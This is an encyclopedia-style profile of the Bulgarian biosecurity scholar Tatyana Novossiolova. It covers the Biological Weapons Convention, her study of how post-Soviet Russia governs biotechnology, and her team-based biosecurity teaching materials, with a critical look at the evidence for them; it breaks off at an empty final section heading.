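# Tatyana Novossiolova: career and work on biological security

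## From Bradford to Sofia: the career and the treaty at its centre

Tatyana Novossiolova is a Bulgarian social scientist who studies how states, laboratories and scientists can prevent biology from being used as a weapon. She is a Senior Analyst at the Center for the Study of Democracy, a policy institute in Sofia, and earned both her degrees at the University of Bradford in England. She is known mainly for a 2017 book on how Russia governs biotechnology, a handbook on teaching life scientists about the misuse of their research, and papers and talks on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons. Her training is in international relations and politics, so she studies rules, institutions and habits more than microbes, and most of her research relates to the treaty.

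### What the Convention bans

The Convention came into force on 26 March 1975. Kiribati became its 189th member state, or "state party", in May 2025. In *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Lele (2025) called it the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned their use in war but left states free to make and store them.

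Under the treaty, a state may hold microbes or toxins (poisons made by living things) only in kinds and amounts that a peaceful or protective purpose can justify. There is no list of forbidden germs. Growing anthrax bacteria is therefore lawful in a vaccine plant but not in a weapons factory. The drafters had little choice, because nearly everything a biological weapons programme needs also has a legitimate use in medicine, farming or industry. Specialists call research or technology "dual use" when it serves peaceful ends but could also be used to do harm.

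A ban on purposes is hard to police, and the Convention provides very few means of doing so. The chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997, has a standing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States declare their stocks and relevant plants to it, and its inspectors visit them. The Convention has no comparable body. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members hold a veto. Members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks these reports and many states don't submit them.

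### How the member states run it

The main event is the review conference, held about every five years. Delegates review how the treaty is working, try to agree on a final document and set a programme for the years until the next one. They decide by consensus, so one state can block the final document.

One such programme matters a good deal for this career. The Fifth Review Conference, in 2002, chose five topics for the following years, which Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, list in full:

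- national laws to carry out the ban, including criminal penalties
- national oversight of dangerous microbes and toxins
- international responses to alleged use and suspicious outbreaks
- disease surveillance
- codes of conduct for scientists

The last of these put the behaviour of working scientists on the agenda of an arms control treaty and is the closest to Novossiolova's own work.

Between review conferences the states hold smaller meetings. In August 2018 they held a series of Meetings of Experts, including one on cooperation and assistance. Its task was to "discuss and promote common understanding and effective action", which did not change the treaty's obligations, according to *Chemical and biological security threats* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which reviews these meetings in its yearbook. A formal Meeting of States Parties usually follows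 in December. The 2022 review conference added a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification among its topics.

The treaty's permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, which the 2006 review conference created inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The unit began with only three people, and the 2022 conference agreed to add a fourth. It prepares the meetings, collects the yearly reports and helps states that ask for advice, but it has no power to carry out inspections.

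Academics, campaign groups and other outsiders can play only a marginal role. The 2020 edition of SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* mentions technical briefings, side events and a joint position paper from non-governmental organisations at the 2019 expert meetings, alongside states' working papers. Side events are talks or panels held alongside the official meeting that may inform delegates, but no decisions are made at them.

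Because the treaty has no inspectorate, much of the practical work of prevention falls to national law and laboratory staff. Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents, for example by using a sealed cabinet to keep a virus away from a technician. Biosecurity means protecting agents, knowledge and technology from theft or deliberate misuse, for example by locking a freezer and recording who opens it. The two can overlap, since the lock also helps against carelessness. Novossiolova and colleagues sort international rules by whether they aim to prevent accidental or deliberate release, though they also count rules against naturally occurring disease as biosafety. They use "biological security" to mean success in reducing both kinds of risk.

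### Bradford

The best account of Novossiolova's school and undergraduate years is in the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Dual-Use Science and Bioethics* (Novossiolova, 2015). She credited one schoolteacher with starting a lasting interest in biology, and the First English Language School in Sofia with developing her critical thinking and attention to detail. She then took a BA in International Relations and Security Studies at Bradford, in England. In her second year Simon Whitby, who taught there, brought up dual use in the life sciences during an arms control class. This was the first time she had heard of the problem, or at least the first time it caught her attention.

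Whitby and his colleague Malcolm Dando then let her work alongside them on projects to teach scientists about biosecurity, first as an intern and later as a doctoral candidate. In 2015 she spoke of five years of such opportunities, so she probably started around 2010.

Novossiolova's thesis names two supervisors, Jim Whitman and Whitby. She thanks Whitman, a professor, above all for his guidance early on, when she was struggling to find a direction. Dando was not her supervisor, though he appears beside her on many later papers. Together with Whitby, he brought her into the education projects. He was a mentor and senior colleague, and later a regular co-author.

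According to the speaker notes in *Biosecurity Education* (2017), a flyer on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Dando trained as a biologist at St Andrews in Scotland and did postdoctoral work at the universities of Michigan and Oregon. In the 1970s the British Ministry of Defence funded his fellowships at the University of Sussex in operational research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions. He then turned to arms control, mainly chemical and biological, and later to teaching life scientists about dual use. He is now an emeritus professor at Bradford. Whitby was a senior lecturer in peace studies there in 2019.

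*Security Education for Scientists*, a set of slides by Dando from the early 2010s, lists only six people at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, including Novossiolova. The slides also cite a briefing paper on what biology teaching could learn from nuclear security education, which she wrote with Graham Pearson in 2012, three years before her doctorate. Pearson had run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down from 1984 to 1995 and later became a visiting professor at Bradford. As a doctoral student, Novossiolova learned from people who had spent decades on the treaty and wanted it to be stronger. This gave her unusual access, but it also means that much of her early work comes from one school of thought, which has a settled view that education is a missing part of the Convention.

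Novossiolova received her PhD in 2015 for a thesis on the governance of biotechnology in post-Soviet Russia. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, supported the doctorate. Sources differ slightly on the name of the degree. It is "Politics and International Security" in the UN flyer and "International Politics and Security" in her profile from the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA). The title page of the thesis lists only Doctor of Philosophy, in the Faculty of Social Sciences.

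### The move to Sofia

Her work straight after the doctorate is less clear. Palgrave Macmillan published her book on Russia in July 2017, and its author page describes her as a Wellcome Trust Scholar at Bradford's Division of Peace Studies, but publishers often write such notes well before a book comes out and seldom revise them. By 5 December 2017, when she spoke at a side event in Geneva, she was a Programme Manager at the Landau Network-Fondazione Volta in Italy, according to the flyer. She already knew the people there, having thanked Maurizio Martellini and the staff of the Landau Network, then under the name Centro Volta, in her thesis.

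Her next post was at the Center for the Study of Democracy. No source gives the year she started, but it was most likely 2018 or 2019. She does not appear in the staff list in *Administration and Management*, a section of the Center's 2017 annual report. The November 2019 paper with Whitby, Dando and Pearson gives her position as Research Fellow in the Center's Law Program. Together with the Geneva flyer, these sources show that she joined after early December 2017 and no later than November 2019.

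She was still a Research Fellow in June 2021, according to the author's note in Novossiolova (2021), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks written for the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks. By the end of 2024 she had become a Senior Analyst, the title given in the Center for the Study of Democracy's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) and in her IFBA profile. Two undated pages, SIPRI's *Dr Tatyana Novossiolova* and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for the Study of Democracy*, still have the older title and are probably out of date. The Consortium's page also lists her as the Center's contact person.

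Sources differ on which part of the Center she now belongs to. The 2024 annual report puts her in the Law Program. The contributors' notes in Lele, whose preface is dated June 2025, list her as Senior Analyst in the "Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and Geoeconomics Programmes". Those names do not appear among the annual report's five programmes, which are law, economics, energy and climate, security, and sociology. The Center may have reorganised in the first half of 2025, or she may have described her work by subject. Both sources give her the same rank, so "Senior Analyst at the Center for the Study of Democracy" is a safe description.

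The Center is an independent, non-profit think tank founded in late 1989 that works on issues such as corruption, organised crime, energy policy and foreign influence. Its Law Program does research, training and lobbying for legal reform, much of it unrelated to biological security, including work on whistleblower protection, the treatment of young offenders, domestic violence and workplace discrimination.

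Biological security is a small part of this work, classed under "hybrid threats", meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as disinformation and cyber attacks. In 2024 the Center published a report on the organised spread of false stories about weapons of mass destruction. It also ran a two-day workshop on safeguarding biotechnology, where officials, researchers and companies discussed transfers of sensitive biological materials and equipment. The annual report credits the Center as a whole, so her own share can only be inferred, but nobody else on the Law Program's staff list has an obvious connection to the subject. Some of the money came from a US State Department grant for work against such disinformation and cyber attacks, which provided about 201,000 leva of the Center's roughly 4.4 million in grant income in 2024.

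This setting probably explains a shift in her interests. The Bradford projects were about what scientists know and how to teach them. She has continued that work in Sofia, and the IFBA profile now also lists disinformation among the problems she studies.

### Other roles

Novossiolova kept working with her old colleagues after the move. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, January 2021), which she wrote with Lijun Shang, Dando, Whitby and two others, sets out options for strengthening the chemical and biological weapons treaties. London Metropolitan University chose the report for funding from a British public research fund. All six authors have ties to the university's Biological Security Research Centre, which Shang directs. London Metropolitan University's *Biological Security Research Centre* lists Novossiolova as a member, along with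 Dando, Whitby, Michael Crowley and Brett Edwards. Her membership looks like a working tie rather than a second job, since her main affiliation throughout is in Sofia. Through the centre she has also co-written a series of cartoons on dual use.

The centre is building an international network for biological security education, similar in scope to the International Atomic Energy Agency's network for nuclear security. The idea is close to the one in her 2012 paper with Pearson, which suggests that such efforts move slowly. London Metropolitan University's *London Met academics call for global biosecurity education* reports that the chemical weapons body has an advisory board on education and outreach, while comparable efforts for the Convention have been slower to take hold.

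Also in 2021, she worked as an international consultant to the Project Coordinator in Ukraine of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of European, Central Asian and North American states. Her job was to help develop an advanced training programme in biosafety and biosecurity for Ukrainian laboratory staff.

Her work with IFBA goes back further. According to the profile, which is undated but must be from 2021 or later, she had contributed in different roles for more than eight years. The latest is a seat on the federation's Equity-Focused Coordinating Committee, which tries to bring a wider range of people into biosafety and biosecurity.

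## Fieldwork and documents: how Russia governs biotechnology

Novossiolova's longest study is her doctoral thesis, *Dual-Use Science and Bioethics*, which she turned into the 2017 book *Governance of Biotechnology in Post-Soviet Russia*. When she began the thesis, the Russian government was investing in biotechnology after years of decline. The country had also inherited what remained of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Novossiolova asked how far, and by what means, Russia could reconcile its expanding biotechnology with the institutions and habits left over from the Soviet Union.

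The book seems to follow the thesis closely. Novossiolova divides its nine chapters into the same two parts, one on how governments manage biotechnology in general and one on Russia. The publisher's summary also repeats part of the thesis's first hypothesis word for word.

### The argument from culture

Novossiolova has two hypotheses. The first is that every country's way of governing science is shaped by its history, culture and politics, and that these legacies now confront a technology that changes very fast. The second is that Russia is a special case. She argues that long authoritarian rule, an intensive weapons programme and continuing scientific strength make the challenge there "unprecedented in its nature and scale". Both work better as starting assumptions than as testable hypotheses, because it is hard to think of an interview that could have refuted the first, and the second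 compares Russia with countries where she did no fieldwork.

Drawing on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz and the British systems thinker Geoffrey Vickers, Novossiolova begins by treating culture as the shared beliefs and routines by which people judge what is normal. Most people refrain from murder because they think it is wicked, and only secondarily because the law punishes it. People follow laboratory rules for much the same reasons, so a government that changes the rules but not the outlook of the staff may change very little. The professional culture of scientists is also part of the national culture and takes on some of its features.

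Cultures change slowly. Vickers tied the pace to the human life span, because people judge new situations by standards they have acquired over many years. Biotechnology changes faster. Novossiolova's example is the 2011 dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Scientists and officials argued about whether journals should publish the work, but by then the researchers had already done it. She concluded that withholding finished results was neither practical nor ethically desirable, and that there was no international procedure for raising such concerns before an experiment starts.

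Novossiolova borrows the term "structural inertia" from management studies, where it describes organisations that keep their old ways after their surroundings have changed. She uses it to describe how Soviet-style power relations and ways of thinking survived after 1990 among the people who run, fund and practise Russian biotechnology. Soviet science had depended on state money since the 1920s, and officials decided who could travel abroad and what scientists could publish. Official ideology also held that science in a just society was moral by definition, which gave scientists little reason to ask where their work might lead. If these habits persist while the technology advances rapidly, Russia will gain new capabilities but still lack people who are used to questioning them.

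### Documents, interviews and a stay in Geneva

Novossiolova worked mainly from documents in Russian and English, including laws, government programmes, official statements, newspapers and earlier scholarship. She also visited Russia twice, in April 2014 and May 2015, judging by the dates in her footnotes. She chose Moscow and Akademgorodok, a science town near Novosibirsk, because both are leading centres of research and its administration. There she interviewed life scientists and ethics teachers at three universities and five research institutes. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that she had topics to cover but could follow up freely. At one institute she toured a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

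She conducted the interviews in Russian, took notes instead of taping them, and agreed the English wording of direct quotations with the people she quoted. From September to December 2014 she was based at the Convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, and she also spoke to Russian delegates at Convention meetings. She met scientists from other former Soviet republics at seminars and conferences in Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Tajikistan.

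This gave Novossiolova unusual access for an outsider, but the sample is small and far from random. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed, though her footnotes cite interviews on at least five dates. Eight institutions in two of Russia's best-connected scientific centres cannot represent provincial laboratories. Scientists who would discuss dual use with a visitor from a British university were probably more open than most, so the interviews may well understate the secrecy she was studying. She kept her interviewees anonymous, a sensible precaution in a country that had prosecuted scientists for allegedly disclosing state secrets, but readers therefore cannot check a quotation or tell whether two remarks come from the same person.

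Novossiolova describes herself as a native Russian who has spent most of her life abroad, first in Bulgaria and then in Britain, and says this affects how she sees Russian science. As a social scientist, she is also an outsider in the laboratory. She acknowledged the bias and kept personal reflections out of her analysis, which is honest but gives readers no way to measure how much it affected her work. Her background helped too, since much of the material exists only in Russian. She could have mentioned another source of bias, which is that her work in biosecurity education gave her some stake in finding that Russia taught too little of the subject.

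### Secrecy and state control

Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet agency dating from the 1970s, served as cover for biological weapons research in laboratories around the country. Western governments learned much of what they know about it from Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, two senior science administrators who defected to Britain and the United States respectively.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme, and Russia declared its past work to the other members of the Convention. According to Novossiolova, analysts found significant gaps between that declaration and the defectors' accounts, and Russia never submitted a revised version. British and American teams visited several non-military sites under an agreement made the same year, but the three military institutes stayed closed to them.

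An accident in 1979 is her clearest example of Soviet secrecy continuing after the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. A team under the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the cases and found that most of the victims had lived, worked or done army reserve training in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from a military microbiology facility. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April, two or three days before the first people fell ill. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility. Novossiolova writes that the Russian government has never openly acknowledged whether the military was involved. This is slightly overstated, because Yeltsin told a newspaper in 1992 that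 military work had been the cause. But no full official account followed, and nobody has been held responsible for the deaths.

Secrecy also affected ordinary research. In 2006 customs officers at a Moscow airport confiscated twenty vials of harmless typhus vaccine strains from Oleg Mediannikov, a microbiologist travelling to a partner laboratory in Marseille. The health ministry had approved the export, but the authorities accused him of smuggling for bioterrorism. One scientist in Novosibirsk joked to Novossiolova that it was possible to send biological material abroad, but nobody in Russia had done it yet. Foreign funding also became harder to get when a 2008 decree cut the number of international donors whose grants were tax-free from 101 to 12.

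The Soviet Union had employed about 192,000 people in more than 130 microbiological factories, but by 2015 Russia had only about 0.1 per cent of the world biotechnology market. The government's 2012 programme, BIO 2020, aimed to make the country a global leader in the industry. Western sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 gave the government another reason to promote domestic production. Novossiolova found that the official plans emphasised the benefits of biotechnology and left little room for public debate about the risks.

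Her longest example of state control is the reform of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In 2013 the government pushed through a law, drafted in secret by unnamed authors, that merged the Academy with its medical and agricultural counterparts. More than a thousand institutes, hospitals and museums passed to a new federal agency, and scientists protested. Novossiolova presents this as a continuation of Soviet patterns, but she also describes the Academy as a conservative body that had fought to keep its Soviet-era privileges. This is a weakness in the idea of inertia, because if resisting reform and imposing it by decree both count as Soviet habits, it is hard to say what Russia could have done in 2013 that would not have counted.

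### Safety drill and the missing lessons on misuse

Novossiolova's most useful finding is a sharp contrast between training in biosafety and training in biosecurity. Russian biosafety goes back to a plague laboratory of the late imperial period. An institute at Saratov was running specialised courses by 1923, and by the late 1940s nobody could work with dangerous microbes without completing one. Staff still must requalify every five years. In high-containment laboratories they have their temperature taken daily and work under a two-person rule. If someone does not turn up or call within two hours, the line manager must find out why.

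The rules set the order in which staff put on and take off the anti-plague suit. The gloves come off last, and the wearer dips them in disinfectant after removing each of the other items, presumably so that bare skin never touches a contaminated surface. A researcher in Moscow told Novossiolova about practising the sequence repeatedly until it was right. Another researcher agreed that the training was good, but said that nobody had explained the reason for the order or encouraged trainees to think about it. Knowing the reason, the researcher said, would have made the order easier to remember.

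The second remark illustrates her argument that people can follow a safety routine perfectly and never learn to ask what it is for. But she recorded it in Odessa, Ukraine, so it is better evidence for a training tradition that the Soviet republics shared than for what Russian institutes were teaching in 2015.

Biosecurity barely featured in the formal training of life scientists. The Saratov institute covered bioterrorism in one of its courses, and VECTOR, the Siberian centre that holds one of the world's two official smallpox collections, taught some elements of biosecurity. Novossiolova names three universities as exceptions, all of which covered the subject within bioethics: Novosibirsk State University, Moscow State University and Siberian Federal University in Krasnoyarsk. Elsewhere, bioethics mostly dealt with medical practice and, in the laboratory, the humane treatment of animals.

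Some of the measures she describes under biosafety, such as the two-person rule, the visitor register and the record of who asks for access to the pathogen collection, also protect against theft. Russian normally uses the same word, *bezopasnost'*, for safety and security, which makes the two harder to separate. Physical security may therefore have been better than the contrast suggests, but there was no discussion of how someone might misuse the research itself.

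Novossiolova gives several reasons for the gap. Health officials thought deliberate misuse less urgent than everyday disease. Many scientists distrusted outside interference, with good cause, since under Stalin the state had backed the false genetics of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and persecuted researchers who disagreed. She also reports a common view that the problem is how individuals apply science, not science itself. In her footnote for that view, she cites one newspaper article as an example, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession.

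A sculpture group in Moscow includes a figure captioned "pseudoscience" in Russian and "irresponsible science" in English. The Russian philosopher Boris Yudin attributed the mismatch partly to the weakness in Russia of the idea that scientists are responsible to society.

Little of this is unique to Russia. Novossiolova concedes that hardly any state escapes the pressure to commercialise quickly and keep up with rivals. She also says that Cold War regulators in general defined risk narrowly, as a technical matter inside the laboratory, and left most decisions to scientists. She contrasts Russia with the West, where she says debate about dual use was prominent, but specialists may have held that debate without ordinary biology students in Britain or France hearing any of it. Comparing courses in several countries would have tested the contrast. Russia's weapons programme, incomplete declaration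 and closed military institutes are much stronger grounds for treating it as a special case.

### "Missed opportunities" and the protocol proposal

Novossiolova concludes that the governance of Russian biotechnology after 1991 is "a vivid illustration of missed opportunities". The end of the Soviet Union offered a chance to build a more open system, but she says the old one survived almost intact beneath democratic institutions and a market economy. She accepts that Russia had the necessary laws, including a criminal code that punished bioterrorism with 15 years to life. But she criticises the country for having many programmes to make biotechnology grow and very few to deal with the ethical, social and security problems that growth might bring.

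Her own evidence does not fully support the phrase "almost intact". She also reports competitive grants with peer review, Western-style patent laws and scientists who organised publicly against the 2013 reform, none of which fits the Soviet model. She only partly answers her original question, explaining at length why the new biotechnology is hard to reconcile with the old habits but saying much less about how to do it, beyond more openness and a change of professional outlook. She leaves the effect of engaging scientists with dual use to further research, and takes it up in her work on education.

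In the conclusion, Novossiolova also discusses a Russian proposal that seemed to suggest the opposite. In August 2014, at a meeting of experts in Geneva, Russia called for a legally binding protocol to the Convention. It wanted to revive a 1994 negotiating mandate and create an Organisation for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, modelled on the chemical weapons body, with a secretariat, an executive council and a conference of member states. The protocol would cover investigations of alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks, help for states under attack, peaceful cooperation and the review of new science. Novossiolova does not list routine inspections among its main topics.

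Novossiolova calls the proposal a positive signal, "if genuine", and gives two reasons for doubt. Russia declared that the substantive paragraphs of the report from the December 2014 meeting had no approved status and so could not bind it. Then in August 2015 its delegation accused other members of dubious activities bordering on non-compliance. These are weak grounds on their own, because a state can want a protocol and still object to a report or suspect other members. She made a better argument in an earlier chapter, that a government that sincerely wanted international investigations could have begun by opening its three military institutes.

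The publisher's page for the book carries two comments, both from Bradford. Graham Pearson, whom Novossiolova had thanked in the thesis and written with before, agrees that Soviet-style inertia amounts to a missed opportunity and recommends the book to officials, academics and industry in all countries. Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies, calls it timely. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so these provide little evidence of how specialists on Russia received the book.

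### Russia since the thesis

At the end of 2020 Russia adopted a federal law on biological safety that covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in one framework. The law strengthened the formal rules, which Novossiolova had already judged to be in place. It does not by itself change what biology students learn about misuse, so her main criticism could still hold.

Russia's conduct under the Convention has further supported her doubts. The US State Department accused Russia in 2005 of keeping an offensive programme. In 2014, as Novossiolova noted, it said only that the position was unclear, but in 2021 it repeated the accusation, which Russia denies. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine and the United States were carrying out military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Several of those laboratories had received American money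 under a programme that Congress created in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons.

Russia called a formal consultative meeting of the Convention's members, which ended without agreement. It then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. On 2 November 2022, only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

This was the same behaviour that had worried Novossiolova in 2015, but on a much larger scale. It does not prove that the protocol proposal was insincere, since Russian diplomats can reply that a standing organisation could have investigated the claims. The Russian arms control specialist Natalia Kalinina, whom Novossiolova quotes, had predicted something similar. She wrote that without international inspections and clear criteria for reporting, states would keep accusing one another, more or less loudly depending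 on the politics of the moment.

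## Teaching scientists about misuse: methods, materials and results

The gap that Novossiolova found in Russian biology courses exists in many other countries. Researchers had questioned working life scientists in Britain, the United States, Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 paper on synthetic biology, these scientists knew little about the Convention or about how others might misuse their work. Smith, Martin and Novossiolova (2016), writing in *Microorganisms*, were not surprised, because biology courses seldom cover the subject. The one exception they saw to the general lack of interest was the debate over "gain-of-function" experiments, such as the 2011 bird flu work, which give a microbe new traits.

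Novossiolova and Dando doubted that lectures would do much to change what scientists do. In *Effective and Sustainable Biosecurity Education*, a set of slides for a side event in Geneva, Novossiolova, Mancini and Dando (2013) quoted the US National Academies' view that people are bad at connecting separate fields of knowledge unless education helps them do it. A student might memorise the text of the Convention and still not think of it when planning an experiment. Novossiolova and her colleagues concluded that the method of teaching matters as much as the content.

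Their answer was active learning, in which students work through cases and problems themselves while the teacher mostly guides. Their evidence was *How People Learn*, a National Academies review from 2000, which found that students taught this way are more likely to apply what they know in a new situation without prompting. This is useful because a scientist may meet a dual-use problem years after the course, with no teacher to point it out. But the review was about education in general and offers little evidence about how working scientists behave.

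In *Preventing Biological Threats*, a guide published by Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues (2015), Lida Anestidou and Jay Labov compared two imaginary classes studying Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism. In one, the teacher hands out a list of what Wakefield did wrong and tests the students on it a month later, so they could score well just by memorising the handout. In the other, students get the same list without being told that the actions were wrong, vote on each item, argue with a neighbour and vote again. Anestidou and Labov mistakenly say that Wakefield blamed a mercury compound in the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained it.

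### A seminar on the dual-use dilemma

Novossiolova chose team-based learning, a form of active learning that two colleagues at Bradford, Simon Tweddell and Rebecca McCarter, had introduced her to. Her main example is a three-hour seminar at Bradford in November 2012. Thirty people came, mostly students of the life sciences, international relations, engineering and law. The organisers divided the students into four mixed teams and put the tutors and two biosecurity experts in a fifth.

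About a week before the seminar, all participants received summaries of two American reports on biotechnology and security and a short article on teaching research ethics. The seminar opened with a 15-minute closed-book test of five multiple-choice questions, which they answered individually. In one question, they had to choose the best definition of the dual-use dilemma. The expected answer was the usual definition, legitimate use with a risk of misuse, and the wrong answers included research with both civilian and military applications.

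The teams then took the same test together. Members who had chosen different answers had to explain why. This reveals misunderstandings and shows who has not done the reading, and Novossiolova counts on the resulting pressure from teammates to make people prepare. The organisers compared the individual and team results and went over the difficult questions.

The teams then worked on an applied problem, a simplified version of the bird flu dispute. Each team had 20 minutes to agree on how the people involved could have handled it better. The options ranged from publishing the results in full straight away to never doing the experiment. One option was that the press was to blame, and another was that the scientists should have weighed the risks and benefits when they first thought of the work. All the teams held up their answer cards at once, so that none could copy another, and then defended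 their choices. The reasoning is what counts in this exercise, since several of the options are defensible.

Novossiolova changed one important fact in the scenario. Students read that the scientists leading the experiments were "utterly unaware" of the concerns their work might raise. In a footnote to her chapter, she explains that this was hypothetical and meant to provoke discussion. Ron Fouchier, the lead Dutch scientist, had in fact long taken part in Dutch debates on dual use and had helped with a national code of conduct on biosecurity. The change steers students towards concluding that scientists need more education. The true story would have made a harder and better exercise, because Fouchier already knew about dual use when he went ahead with the experiments.

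For the last task, the teams had 25 minutes to design a poster about dual use and then voted for the best. The organisers planned to turn the two winners into full posters and perhaps show them at a Convention meeting the following August. The seminar ended with a discussion and a short questionnaire.

### From briefing papers to cartoons

The earliest of the materials, a 2012 briefing paper with Pearson on nuclear security education, gave advice on policy. Some later authors date it to 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had set up its network for that field in 2010, and universities use it to share textbooks, courses and training for teachers. *Enhancing Biosecurity Education* (Novossiolova, 2015), a set of slides for another side event, listed what biology should copy from the nuclear field, including leadership by states, international coordination, steady funding and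 a plan with clear milestones. These materials were not tested in a classroom because they were proposals to governments.

A second briefing paper, in 2013, moved from who should organise the teaching to how to do it. It was the basis for the slides with Mancini and Dando, who presented the Bradford seminar to delegates as their example and suggested a similar short course. They already called team-based learning "an efficient and effective technique" for teaching biosecurity, a strong claim to base on a seminar of 30 people.

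By the end of 2015 there was a textbook for the students themselves, *Preventing Biological Threats*, which has 21 chapters and is free online. Novossiolova edited it with Whitby, Dando and Gerald Walther, and the Canadian and British governments paid for it. She wrote the chapter on team-based learning and shared the introduction and conclusion with Whitby. Other authors wrote about the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the FBI's contacts with biologists, and biosecurity in Denmark, Jordan, South Africa and Canada. In her 2015 slides, Novossiolova described the main audience as undergraduates in the life sciences. The University of Bradford's announcement recommended the book more broadly, to everyone active in the field, from researchers to policy-makers.

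The companion volume, *Biological Security Education Handbook* (Novossiolova, 2016), is for teachers. It provides ready-made exercises for chapters 2 to 18 of the guide, each with test questions, a multiple-choice problem and a practical task. A session lasts about two hours, including 45 minutes for the practical task. Novossiolova also added an "appeal" after the tests, in which students may argue that a question is badly worded or that the official answer is wrong, and the teacher has to take their arguments seriously.

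In one practical task, students imagine that they have published research on a fungus that attacks coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Their country's armed forces then use the research to destroy plantations in a neighbouring state without its consent, and reports of harm to people and the environment begin to appear. The team has to decide how to check the reports, whom to contact and how to persuade sceptical colleagues. The research was legitimate and the students' own government misused it, so following laboratory rules would not have prevented the problem.

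The grant for the guide included money for an Arabic translation. At the end of 2016 Smith and colleagues reported that translators were working on Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian versions of both books. These languages fit the places where Novossiolova and her colleagues had tried out the method before the handbook was published. The handbook lists ten events between 2012 and 2015, in Britain, Georgia, Jordan, Ukraine, Moldova, Morocco, Tajikistan and the United States. Some used only parts of the format. The audiences ranged from 22 students in Jordan to 100 researchers, laboratory specialists and epidemiologists in Moldova, and the attendance figures add up to 514.

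In 2017 Novossiolova reported on a pilot table-top exercise, in which participants talked through their response to an invented event. Such a pilot can show whether an exercise runs smoothly, but it provides little evidence about lasting effects.

The cartoons came out of the London Metropolitan University project on biological and chemical security. Novossiolova, Dando and Shang made the five-part series, which they described with Whitby in a 2022 paper. The themes include dual use, codes of conduct and the need for education. In the poster *Promoting Awareness of Biological Security in the Life Sciences*, Novossiolova explains that the cartoons are mainly for people who work in the life sciences and that teachers can use them in place of written scenarios. A team looks at a scene and discusses what it means for security. Pictures should also need less translation, which helps a group that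 teaches in many countries. The poster includes no results from classes that used the cartoons.

### How well the method has been tested

Team-based learning is the only method that has been compared with others, and the comparison is weak. In her chapter of the guide, Novossiolova used answers from six seminars that a European project held in 2012. She compared 45 people who had active teaching, at Bradford and Delft, with 165 who heard lectures in Milan, Turin, Coimbra and Granada, and also compared the 30 people at the Bradford seminar with 210 others. She reports that active learning, and team-based learning in particular, had better results.

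The numbers are not quite consistent. If 30 of the 45 active learners were at Bradford, then 15 were at Delft, and the participants outside Bradford should total 180. The figure of 210 is the total for all six seminars. Either she counted the Bradford participants on both sides of the comparison or the caption contains an error.

A bigger problem is that the whole comparison rests on one question, which asked people to define the dual-use dilemma. The Bradford participants also answered this question in their tests, and Novossiolova doesn't say when in each seminar people answered it for the comparison. If the answers came from the individual test, they show the effect of reading at home, before any teamwork. If they came from the end of the seminar, the Bradford group had already answered the question twice and discussed it.

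The question is also a poor measure of understanding. The answer "civilian and military application" counted as wrong, yet the same guide's glossary defines dual-use technology in almost those words. Choosing a definition from a list is also the kind of recall that Anestidou and Labov, one chapter earlier, warn teachers not to mistake for real learning.

The groups were also at different universities in several countries, and nobody assigned people at random to a lecture or a team. Bradford had an active biosecurity group, and its 30 participants included tutors and two biosecurity experts. The results could reflect a real advantage for team-based learning, but they would look much the same if the Bradford group had known more to begin with.

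The questionnaire at the end of the Bradford seminar is more informative, partly because the answers were less flattering. Asked what they had gained, 41 per cent of participants mentioned insight into team-based learning itself, the most common answer. Only 34 per cent mentioned a better understanding of dual use, misuse and security, and 21 per cent mentioned research ethics. In a group of about 30, the gap between the top two answers is only about two people, but it is still slightly worrying if participants in a biosecurity seminar mainly remember the teaching method. Asked what to remember about dual use, 41 per cent mentioned risks and effects on society and 38 per cent mentioned the need for awareness among scientists.

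For the other seminars, the handbook describes the feedback only as "generally positive". Enjoying a class has some value if it makes people listen, but none of these results shows that anyone behaved differently afterwards. Novossiolova reports no follow-up to see whether participants had changed a project, raised a concern with a colleague or remembered the material six months later.

She nevertheless calls the effectiveness of team-based learning "proven". General research on active learning gives good reason to prefer it to lectures, and a two-hour seminar takes little enough time that modest evidence may justify running one. It is not yet known whether such teaching makes the misuse of biology less likely.

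### Can a seminar stop a determined misuser?

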